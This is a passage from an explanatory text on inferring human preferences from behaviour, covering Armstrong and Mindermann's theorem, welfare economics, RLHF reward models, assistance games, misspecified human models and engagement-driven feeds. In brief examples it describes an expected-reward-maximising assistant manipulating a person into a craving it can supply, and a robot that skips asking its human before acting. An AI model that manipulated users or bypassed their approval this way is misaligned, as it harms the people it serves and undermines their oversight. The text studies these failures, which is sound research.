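Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can never settle it. They make the observer's task as easy as they can. The observer already knows Kim's whole policy, π, so nothing she does or says will come as a surprise. All that remains is to split the policy into a planner, *p*, and a reward function, *R*. The two are compatible with Kim's behaviour if

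*p*(*R*) = π.

Their theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs Kim's policy whatever reward function it is given. This planner makes her eat the second slice of cake whether she loves cake or hates it, so her behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. It can rule out planners, but only those that don't produce her policy for any reward function. If Kim eats cake at ten in the evening, for example, her planner is not one that makes everybody stop eating at nine.

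The problem doesn't depend on including a planner that ignores what a person wants. Suppose Kim can be in two situations, with the cake on the table or in the cupboard, and can eat or abstain in each, which gives four possible policies. Suppose she also has one of three reward functions: she wants cake, she wants to abstain, or she doesn't care. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. For each reward function, exactly 16 of them produce the policy the observer saw. An observer who began by thinking all 64 equally likely would therefore know no more about Kim's wants after seeing everything she does.

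In terms of probability, the observer needs to know how likely Kim's policy would be under each reward function:

P(π | *R*) = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> P(π | *R*, *p*) P(*p*).

The last term, P(*p*), is the probability the observer gives each planner before seeing anything, and the observer can't get it from Kim's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

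Watching Kim in more environments would not help either. When Grace's twin stayed in town, the observer could reject a reward function that fitted Grace, because the observer held the planner fixed. Here the planner is also unknown, so when a new environment adds entries to Kim's policy, the observer can add matching entries to the planner and keep the same reward function.

An assistant that doesn't know Kim's reward function can't rule out a large loss to her by being cautious. Suppose serving cake is worth 1 to Kim if she wants it and −1 if she wants to abstain, and withholding it is worth the reverse. If the assistant serves cake and she wants to abstain, she ends up 2 units worse off than she could have been. If it tosses a coin, she ends up 1 unit worse off on average, whichever she wants, and no other rule has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result of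 this kind by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the assistant does, at least one reward function consistent with Kim's behaviour makes the loss at least half the largest possible.

The assistant may also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a program that shows people manipulative advertisements, records that they buy the products and infers that they really like what they bought. The purchases are equally consistent with a rational buyer whose wants have changed and a buyer whose wants are the same but whose judgement the advertisements have overridden.

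Even an assistant that thinks the first account very unlikely could have a reason to manipulate people. In an invented example, Kim's ordinary life gives her 5 units of satisfaction out of a possible 1,000. The assistant could make her crave something that it can supply without limit. It thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the craving would count as a real want, worth the full 1,000 units, and that otherwise the change would be worth nothing to her. The craving has an expected value of 10 units, compared with 5 for her ordinary life, so an assistant that maximises expected reward will create it.

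### Why the simplest account may be absurd

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule favours the silly planners. They describe three combinations of planner and reward function that fit any policy but that nobody would believe.

| Combination | Kim's reward function | Her planner |
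|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| No wants at all | 0 for everything | Does what Kim does, whatever the reward function |

If Kim is fully rational in this sense, she wanted to make the vow and then wanted to break it, and she has never made a mistake. If she is fully anti-rational, both choices were mistakes, as was everything else she has done. The fully rational combination is circular in the same way as the utility function that copied its values from the price tags, but it covers a person's whole life instead of one basket.

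Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for Kim's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Running a compatible planner on its reward function produces her policy, and the code to do this might take another 50 bits. No compatible combination can therefore be shorter than 999,950 bits, or there would be a shorter program for the policy. One of the absurd combinations can be built from the policy itself by adding the short instruction "Reward 1 for whatever this policy does, and take the highest reward". If that adds 200 bits, the total is 1,000,200 bits, at most 250 more than the shortest compatible combination.

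A realistic account of Kim therefore can't be much simpler than an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is probably more complex, because it has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account has to include how strong such effects are for each person and product. It also has to include decisions about what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

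This part of the argument is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann cannot prove that every reasonable account is complex without defining "reasonable", and they say that a formal definition would probably already solve the problem. But another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. Suppose we take the best possible account of Kim, reverse the sign of every reward, and replace her planner with one that reverses the signs back before it starts. In the new account, Kim wants the opposite of everything she wants in the original. But the two changes cancel out, so the new account predicts exactly the same behaviour, and it is only a few symbols longer.

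How much a few symbols matter depends on how heavily we penalise length. In the usual version of Occam's razor for programs, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so a theory 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. A difference of 250 bits, which Armstrong and Mindermann might regard as negligible, would be overwhelming, but we have no guarantee that the difference would favour the realistic account.

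Armstrong and Mindermann's claim also depends on the programming language. They acknowledge that it is clearly false in some languages, such as one in which the single digit 0 stands for the correct planner and reward function and every other combination takes millions of digits. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language can briefly express a few basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward function or putting a minus sign in front of a reward function. This is a fair requirement, and ordinary programming languages seem to meet it. To design a language in which Kim's true wants have the shortest description, we would first have to know what those wants are.

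Other measures of simplicity do no better. If we count the program's running time as well as its length, a program for Kim with no wants is still about as good as a program for her policy. If we require only a simple reward function, the account with no wants has the simplest possible reward function. If we require only a simple planner, the fully rational account has a very simple planner. Some have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three absurd accounts, but not a mixture in which Kim has no wants on weekdays and is perfectly rational at weekends.

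### What economists add to the choices

Economists can avoid an unknown planner by assuming that people are perfectly rational, but even that doesn't show what is good for them. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), point out that a person's well-being may depend on the options they had as well as the one they chose, so any behaviour is compatible with any claim about which situations are best for them. In one of their examples, someone chooses candy over an apple. With numbers added, two people might feel like this.

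| Person | Apple, with no candy available | Candy, with both available | Apple, with both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Max | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose Max and Lena each choose candy over another available option. Max simply likes candy. Lena finds its presence an unpleasant temptation, so she would be better off if someone took it away, while Max would be worse off. Asking them whether to take it away may not distinguish them, because Lena might keep the candy to avoid admitting that she is weak.

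In a deliberately extreme example, Kőszegi and Rabin also suggest that a person might be happiest if a painful death were unavoidable, yet choose cake over death whenever she can. Her choices could not refute this, because having a choice means that death is avoidable. We reject the idea because of what we already believe about people, and Kőszegi and Rabin think economists should state such beliefs openly and use them.

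They use this approach to identify mistakes as well as preferences. Suppose a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads three times. She turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. On average, the bet she takes is worth $102.50 and the other $105. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and when she has seen no flips she takes the better bet. If the coin flips don't change how much she values money, she must think tails is due after a run of heads, which is known as the gambler's fallacy.

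Once we know about her mistake, we can learn what she likes from choices that would otherwise be hard to interpret. After three heads, she would rather have four apples on heads and four oranges on tails than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She wrongly thinks tails is now more likely, so she is giving up a piece of fruit for what she believes is a better chance of oranges, which means she prefers oranges. An economist who didn't allow for mistakes could say that she enjoys betting on tails after heads, which would fit her bets, but we couldn't use that explanation to decide which fruit to buy her.

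The added assumption here, that people value money the same however the coin lands, is hard to doubt. As Kőszegi and Rabin note, it would be harder to defend for bets on the stock market, because an investor who expects to be poor after a crash may value money more if one happens.

Bets can also show what people believe about themselves. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin suggest offering someone a small payment if they correctly predict their own later choice. Suppose Kim always bets £1 that she will refuse the second slice, and always eats it. If £1 is too little to change what she does, she has misjudged herself. If she sometimes refuses, the bets are harder to interpret, because she may be using the £1 to give herself a reason to refuse.

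But even a clear mistake may not show what the person wants. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and who would choose that now. During labour, she asks for one. If she underestimated the pain, the later choice is better for her. But if she has a lasting wish to do without and can't keep to it under pressure, someone who wants to help her should hold her to the earlier choice. Kim's assistant has the same problem, because Kim may have made her vow straight after a large lunch, when she couldn't imagine wanting more cake.

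Kőszegi and Rabin answer that economists can test these explanations in other situations, as they test other rival theories. For example, Louis Giordano and colleagues asked long-term heroin addicts how much they would pay for a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Addicts who had no craving at the time offered significantly less than those who did, although the dose would come in the same future situation. This makes it more believable that people in general underestimate cravings and pains they are not feeling. It would be some evidence that the woman in labour underestimated the pain, but even if she did, she might still want, on reflection, to do without the anaesthetic.

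In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) try to avoid such judgements about what lies behind a choice. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The rule ignores circumstances that affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf, such as how a menu lists the options or when the person decides. Suppose Kim ranks three desserts differently at different times.

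| When Kim chooses | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before the party | Fruit | Nothing | Cake |
| At the table | Cake | Fruit | Nothing |

Kim never chooses nothing when she could have fruit, so fruit is better for her than nothing. Her choices between cake and the other two conflict, so the rule does not rank cake against either. An assistant that followed this cautious rule could safely put out fruit but would have no guidance about the cake, where Kim most needs help. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a loop, however inconsistent the person is, and that no other ranking can tell more options apart without sometimes overruling a choice.

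To get an answer, someone has to decide that certain choices don't count. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices that people make when they misunderstand their options, and would use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to identify them. If Kim took the second slice because she thought it was sugar-free, excluding that choice would remove the conflict. But if she knew exactly what it was, they hold that her choices can't show whether to follow the earlier decision or the later one. They argue that letting Kim decide in advance which of her choices should count wouldn't settle the matter fairly, because she would be making that decision away from the cake, as she did yesterday.

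Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* compares this kind of rule with one that follows only the choices people make after rational deliberation. The second rule might settle Kim's case, but an observer would need evidence of how she reached each decision, and the decisions themselves don't provide it.

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, instead add a theory of how people's choices depart from their preferences. One of their examples has three options in alphabetical order, like a menu of apple pie, brownies and cheesecake. On Mondays, a diner orders cheesecake if it is available, and otherwise apple pie. On Fridays, he orders apple pie if it is available, and otherwise cheesecake. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would not rank apple pie and cheesecake. But suppose he reads down the menu and orders the first thing that is good enough,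 or the best thing on the menu if nothing is. On Mondays, only cheesecake is good enough. On Fridays, apple pie is good enough too, and he reaches it first. If so, he prefers cheesecake, because it meets Monday's standard and apple pie does not.

The diner's choices could have refuted this theory, and they do refute a similar one, in which he takes the last dessert he read about if none is good enough. Under that theory, he would take the brownies when offered only apple pie and brownies on a Monday, but he takes the pie. So a theory of mistakes can be tested once somebody has stated it. But Rubinstein and Salant also assume that the diner has the same preferences all week. If he likes apple pie more on Fridays, they will misidentify the dessert he wants.

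A theory of mistakes can overturn even a consistent choice. Suppose someone ranks four options as C, B, A, D on one occasion and D, B, A, C on another. B comes above A both times, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank B above A. But suppose that whenever people reverse two options by mistake, they also reverse everything between them. This rules out C, B, A, D as the true order, because the second ranking reverses C and D without reversing B and A. Rubinstein and Salant show that only two true orders fit, C, A, B, D and D, A, B, C, and both put A above B. An assistant choosing between A and B for this person would therefore pick A if it used this theory, and B if it relied on the consistent choices.

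### Studying how people make mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that people's wants are unknowable. We judge other people's wants and mistakes every day, and we often agree. If Kim hides the biscuits and is angry with herself after the party, most of her friends will say that she wanted to abstain. Her behaviour alone cannot justify this, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that her friends must share "normative assumptions" about which behaviour counts as a mistake, or which signs show what a person wants. For example, her friends treat anger at oneself as a sign of regret.

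Studying the psychology that people share can help separate wants from mistakes, but only with added assumptions. Suppose psychologists find that thousands of people keep their vows when rested and break them when tired. This supports the view that Kim is weak if we assume that people's wants stay the same as they get tired. Someone who thinks that tired people want cake more can accept the same data. Studying more people also doesn't exclude the absurd accounts, because everyone could have the same perfectly rational planner and their own peculiar wants. The research is still very useful, since a few assumptions that nearly everyone accepts can help interpret many choices.

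Researchers can also ask people which of their own choices were mistakes. Nielsen's *When Choices Are Mistakes* reports a laboratory experiment in which people first said which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, with an incentive to answer seriously. They then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rule. This is good evidence that these people saw the inconsistency as an error and not as an expression of what they wanted.

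Preferring the second answer to the first still requires an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known lottery puzzle. When the researchers argued for one side, some people changed their minds. If people revise their choices partly because of what an experimenter says, an assistant that asks Kim about her mistakes could influence her answer.

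It might help to look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is very strong, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She matches his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, thinks, given his confidence, that she will probably lose, and wants to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and each explains what she did.

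If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This evidence is not in her policy, so the theorem does not apply to it. But we would have to be sure that a variable labelled as an estimate from the cards was labelled correctly, and a brain has no labels. A neuroscientist looking for the part of Alice's brain that estimates her chances would probably start by comparing its activity with her behaviour, and would need assumptions to interpret both.

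Machine learning researchers have tried to learn the planner from data. The method in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) depends on one of two assumptions. The program either learns the planner from examples that specify what the person wants, or starts with a flexible model of someone who is rational apart from random errors and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann, who describe an early version of this work, call it "a promising first try".

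Each assumption provides some of the information that behaviour lacks. If the rewards are known, the program can learn how people fall short of them. But it then has to assume that people plan in the same way when their rewards are unknown. Someone who walks efficiently through a maze for a £10 prize may be much less efficient at keeping away from cake. Starting near rationality makes the program unlikely to infer that Kim wants the opposite of everything she does. It may not help explain her second slice, because a slightly stronger want for cake and slightly weaker willpower are both close to the starting point, and either could fit her behaviour equally well.

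If researchers can learn how someone makes mistakes, the mistakes can be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can approach one of two rewards but may fall into a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which reward they would prefer. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows the person is an optimist can therefore learn more from this choice than from a rational person's.

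Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that the difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power and unlimited data about what people do. He considers a program that observes a user, infers what they want and helps them get it. In the "easy" version of the problem, the program can predict the user perfectly, but to help, it has to find a better policy than the user's. In Kim's place at the party, a program that had learned her policy perfectly would also eat the second slice. To do better than Kim, it would need information about whether eating the slice was a mistake, and more data about what she does would only improve its prediction that she will eat it.

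## What preference-learning systems assume, and what happens when it is false

People who build preference-learning systems don't yet have a complete theory of human mistakes, so they pick a planner, a model of how people's wants lead to their choices, and infer rewards as if it were correct. Christiano and several colleagues did this in 2017 when they trained neural networks to predict which of two pieces of behaviour a person would prefer. Companies later adapted the method to chatbots. Its planner is a formula for how people compare two options, and it includes a normative assumption about which comparisons are mistakes.

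### Scoring answers by comparisons

A company shows people two answers to the same question and asks which is better. It then fits a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, so that the answers people preferred tend to score higher. The usual formula is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

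This is the Boltzmann choice rule for two options, with the rationality parameter β set to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the formula predicts that 82 per cent of raters will prefer A. If only 60 per cent do, training narrows the gap between the scores to about 0.4. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

Engineers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of the training data. Suppose raters compare two answers about how much of a painkiller is safe to take. One is short and correct, while the other is long and confident and gives twice the safe dose. If 70 per cent of raters don't check the dose and prefer the long answer, the best-fitting model scores it about 0.85 higher. The model will predict 70 per cent of new comparisons between such answers correctly, and no model could do better without knowing who the raters are. But a chatbot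 trained on these scores would learn to recommend a dangerous dose, which is presumably not what the raters wanted.

The test is not circular, because the new comparisons could have contradicted the model, just as the consistent shopper's Wednesday basket could have contradicted the economist's prediction. But it only tests how well the model predicts people's judgements. The formula treats whatever raters choose most often as what they want, and the rest as random error. In this example, it counts the 30 per cent who chose the safe answer as mistaken. The method can correct for occasional carelessness but not for a mistake that most raters share, so hiring a few pharmacists would help more than hiring ten times as many of the same raters.

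### Treating every signal as a choice

People also reveal what they want when they correct a machine, give it instructions or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose interpreting all such signals as approximately rational choices. To use a signal, the programmer has to specify the options the person had and the robot behaviour each would lead to. The program then assumes that the person chose among these options by the Boltzmann rule, according to the reward of the resulting behaviour.

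Suppose a robot is carrying a tray towards the stairs and Nora switches it off. If she had done nothing, it would have gone down the stairs, so she chose to have it stand still instead. Suppose also that the robot initially assigned equal probabilities to taking the stairs being 2 units better for her than standing still and to it being 2 units worse. If β is 1, the robot should now assign a probability of 88 per cent to taking the stairs being worse.

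The same approach covers signals that look nothing like a comparison.

| Signal | What else the person could have done | What the robot can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nora says "Do not go into the water" | Given another instruction, such as "Stay still" | She wants it to avoid the water but still do its job |
| Nora scolds the robot | Praised it | It did worse than she expected |
| Nora's carpet has no footprints | Walked across it | She has been avoiding the carpet |

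A program can combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities. If Nora also shouts "Stop", and the shout is as strong a sign as the switch, the robot should be 98 per cent sure that she doesn't want it on the stairs. The program can also work out which kind of feedback is most informative. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were best at the start, when the program knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for refining its estimate.

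This seems to be what the defenders of utility as a hidden cause wanted, since one set of wants has to account for many kinds of evidence. But multiplying the probabilities assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is fixed. Suppose Nora wrongly believes the empty tray is full of hot soup. That belief explains both the switch and the shout, so the second signal gives the robot almost no new information, yet the robot's confidence still rises to 98 per cent. Agreement between mercury and air thermometers would not come from a shared error like this.

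The robot can also be wrong about what else Nora could have done. If she was too far away to reach the switch, her doing nothing doesn't show that she approved. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Rachel Freedman and colleagues found such errors can be catastrophic. Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that a robot with the wrong model of people could infer a worse reward function than a designer would write by hand.

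### Keeping the machine uncertain

Another proposal is to make the machine uncertain about the reward and let it keep learning as it acts. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a machine try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and let the person switch it off.

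How strong this reason is depends on how well the machine thinks the person chooses. Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to Oscar and a 40 per cent chance of costing him 10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 2. If it lets Oscar decide and he always decides correctly, the expected value is 6, because he stops the plan whenever it would hurt him. If he decides correctly with probability *q*, it is

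6*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 4.

Asking Oscar is worth more than the 2 gained by going ahead without him only if *q*, the probability that he is right, is above 0.6. A robot that assumes he is right half the time will therefore go ahead without asking, even if he is right 95 per cent of the time and asking would be worth 5.5. Although the robot is uncertain about what Oscar wants and is trying to help him, its mistake about how he chooses leaves him 3.5 worse off.

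Trusting Oscar too much also causes errors. If he approves the plan and the robot assumes he is never wrong, it will be certain that the plan is good. If he is right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance that the plan is good is about 69 per cent. The robot could treat *q* as unknown too, but then Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies, and the robot cannot tell from Oscar's behaviour alone which of his decisions were mistakes.

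### How much a slightly wrong planner costs

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed planner and the way people actually choose. Programmers can reduce it by adding what psychologists know about human biases, or by learning the planner from data. But Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science. Nobody expects such an account soon, so it matters whether a nearly correct planner gives nearly correct rewards.

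*Human irrationality*, which showed that some biases make a person's wants easier to infer, also tested a program that ignores the bias and assumes the Boltzmann rule. In simulated environments, assuming the wrong planner made the inferred rewards less accurate, and this loss of accuracy was much larger than the differences between biases. In one example, a person can walk to a small reward nearby or a much larger one further away, but she only looks up to four steps ahead. She takes the small reward because she doesn't see the other. A program that assumes the Boltzmann rule infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

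That planner was badly wrong, but Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study planners that are only slightly wrong. They measure the difference between the assumed and actual behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two give every action the same probability. If a person always takes an action that the model gives a 50 per cent chance, the divergence is about 0.69.

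Their first result is that when actions can vary continuously, even a tiny error in the model of behaviour can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Suppose a heating dial runs from 0 to 1. Priya sets it to 0.9, and a program infers that she likes a warm room. But people who want the coldest possible room might behave exactly as the program assumes, except that they are a billion times more likely than it assumes to stop within a particular trillionth of the dial around 0.9. They stop there only about once in a thousand times, so the program's model of their behaviour is almost correct. Yet if Priya's setting falls in that interval, it is overwhelming evidence that she wants the room cold.

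Nobody behaves like this, and Hong and colleagues agree that the example is contrived. It works only because the oddity is at exactly the setting the program happened to see. Their second result excludes such cases by requiring behaviour to change smoothly with the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. The technical name for the condition is strong log-concavity, and a constant *c* measures how strongly it holds. If both the person and the model meet the condition, and only one reward function fits the person's behaviour best, then

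expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / *c*) × divergence,

where the divergence is an average over the situations the person actually gets into. If *c* is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves the limit, so work on better models of people would reliably pay off.

The limit can be very loose, though. Hong and colleagues also work out how far the divergence can rise if the program misjudges how patient someone is. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89, their formula guarantees only that the divergence is below about 3.6. A model could meet that limit and still be much worse than one that gives a 50 per cent chance to something the person always does.

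In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the errors were small. They simulated people who underestimated the role of chance or cared too little about the future as they crossed a grid with traps. They also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program built on the assumption of near-perfect play gave a wrong estimate of where they were trying to land. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real habits into the program's model, the estimate steadily improved.

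This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also improved the model by mixing in the correct answer, for which they used a program trained to imitate the ten players. Researchers who don't know the correct answer may improve one part of a model and make another part worse. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits best, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. It doesn't hold for Grace, whose behaviour in town and at the cottage fitted infinitely many reward functions.

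### Which errors a program can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption and ask which errors in the planner are harmless even with unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred rewards to lead to the same best behaviour as the true rewards, and their stricter one requires both to rank every possible policy in the same order.

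If a program assumes people always choose the best option and that assumption is wrong in any way, it fails both to identify the best behaviour and to rank all the other policies correctly. A program that assumes the Boltzmann rule does better, because it identifies the best behaviour as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action sometimes. But it ranks all the other policies correctly only if the person actually follows the Boltzmann rule, perhaps with a different β.

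Suppose tea is worth 3 to Quentin, coffee 2 and water 0. He chooses tea 60 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent each, because when he isn't paying attention he takes whatever is nearest. A program that assumes the Boltzmann rule will correctly infer that he likes tea best. It will also infer that he likes coffee and water equally, so when the tea runs out it may bring him water.

Neither program tolerates a wrong discount rate or a mistake about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when the two functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that however small either kind of error is, there is no guarantee that the distance will be below 0.5, which they consider very large.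 In earlier work, they had presumed that rewards inferred with a small error would still lead to similar behaviour, but had left the question open.

Grace's shaped rewards show how this can happen. Suppose her discount rate is 0.9, but the observer thinks it is 0.89. The observer can add shaping to her original rewards that cancels out at 0.89, with Φ set to 1,000 for town and 0 for the cottage. The new rewards fit her behavior, since someone with a discount rate of 0.89 would also head for town and stay there. But at 0.9 the shaping doesn't cancel out. Each day she ends up in town, it falls short by 10 (0.01 × 1,000), far more than the 1 she gets from a day there. An assistant that used these rewards with the correct discount rate would take her to the cottage and keep her there.

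If the assistant also planned with 0.89, it would copy what she does and leave her in town. A program that favours small rewards would never have chosen these. But someone else could have wants of this form, and the program would then be wrong about that person. A guarantee has to cover every reward function the person might have, so Skalse and Abate suggest ruling some out in advance. For instance, if we know that only one event matters to someone, an error in the discount rate no longer affects which behaviour is best for them. But we would need to be sure that only one event matters, and we can't learn that from the person's behaviour alone.

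Skalse and Abate also prove that programs based on the Boltzmann rule cannot tolerate tiny errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose Rosa chooses tea 50.1 per cent of the time, and a program records 49.9 per cent. With β set to 1, tea's reward is 0.004 higher than coffee's under the first figure and 0.004 lower under the second. These are opposite preferences, so the distance between them on Skalse and Abate's measure is 1, the largest possible. An observer would need about a million choices to be reasonably sure which figure was right.

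Hong and colleagues would call this a tiny error, because they measure error by the size of the difference between the rewards. Skalse and Abate object that this measure can make opposite reward functions look almost identical, and functions that always lead to the same behaviour look far apart. If Rosa is almost indifferent, Hong and colleagues' measure seems more sensible, since bringing her the wrong drink hardly matters. But if she is extremely careless, with a β of 0.001, tea could be worth 4 more to her than coffee and her choices would still favour it only slightly. As with Iris and Jack, her choices alone can't show which is true.

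The two sets of results don't contradict each other. Better models of people probably improve inferred rewards in many ordinary cases, as in the *Lunar Lander* experiment. But a nearly correct model can still lead to rewards that are far from right, and a designer who has only the person's behaviour may be unable to tell when the rewards are wrong.

### When people change their minds as time passes

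Most programs assume exponential discounting, in which people discount the future at a constant rate, as Grace does. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting often describes people better. It gives a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1 / (1 + *kt*), which falls quickly at first and more slowly later.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example about a gym. Suppose Simon can buy a membership, which costs him 1 unit of reward. He can then exercise, which costs 16, and afterwards enjoy the benefits, worth 30. Going home at any point is worth 0. If *k* is 1, the three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so before he buys the membership, the whole plan is worth

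−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

This is better than going home. But once he has bought it, exercising is the next step and has its full weight, so the rest of the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1.

Now he would rather go home. What he actually does depends on how he deals with this change of mind.

| Simon's planner | What he does |
|---|---|
| Resolute: makes a plan at the start and keeps to it | Buys the membership and exercises |
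| Naive: makes a new plan at each step, without expecting to change his mind | Buys the membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated: expects to change his mind and allows for it | Goes home without buying |

His rewards are the same in all three cases. Given the naive Simon's choices, a program that assumes exponential discounting, with going home worth 0, must infer that he doesn't mind paying for a membership he never uses, and perhaps enjoys it, because otherwise he would have gone straight home. An assistant that relied on this program might renew his membership every year.

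Skalse and Abate prove that even if the program has the correct discounting and the correct planner, unlimited observation of Simon may not show what would be best for him under a different way of discounting. In nearly every environment that lasts a limited number of steps, the rewards that fit his behaviour would not all lead to the same choices under the other discounting, unless both ways of discounting give the next step the same weight relative to the present. Simon gives the next step a weight of 1/2, so his behaviour does not show what he should do with a discount rate of 0.9. A rate of 0.5 gives the next step the same weight as Simon does, but gives the step after that 1/4 instead of his 1/3, and Skalse and Abate show that this difference is also enough to cause errors in some environments.

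This matters because someone who wants to help Simon may not want to copy his impatience. If the assistant weighs his future more evenly than he does, it needs to know more about his rewards than his choices reveal. If it uses his weights, it has to decide whether to follow his preferences from before he buys the membership or after. Kim's assistant had the same problem with her vow and the second slice of cake.

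### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies make such decisions for millions of people at a time. Their ranking programs mostly predict what a user will click on, reply to or keep watching, and show more of it. In April 2023, Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. The normative assumption behind these programs is that people want to see what they engage with.

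Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this assumption with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking program would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed the person both sets, mixed in random order, and asked questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

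The comparison with recent tweets matters because a user whose feed is full of angry tweets may simply follow angry people. Milli and colleagues found that the ranking program showed more emotional tweets, and more tweets hostile to the other political side, than the chronological feed did. People said that the political tweets it selected made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer those tweets to the ones in the chronological feed. Readers also reported feeling happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious with the program's selections. The researchers had expected the program to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, since companies want users to come back.

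Twitter's experiments found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. But this doesn't show that the ranked feed is better for them, any more than a smoker's purchases show that cigarettes are good for the smoker.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan describe how people can spend more time on a feed that is worse for them. In their model, each user has impulsive preferences, which respond to the next post, and forward-looking preferences about whether the time is well spent. Suppose the time Tess takes to read a post would be worth 1 unit to her if she spent it on something else. With one feed, she reads 10 posts worth 3 units each and then stops, for a net gain of 20. With another, she finds it hard to stop and reads 40 posts worth 1.2 units each, for a net gain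 of only 8. She still has a good reason to open the app every day, so neither her time on it nor her return the next day shows that the second feed is worse for her. A company that maximised the number of posts she read would choose the second feed.

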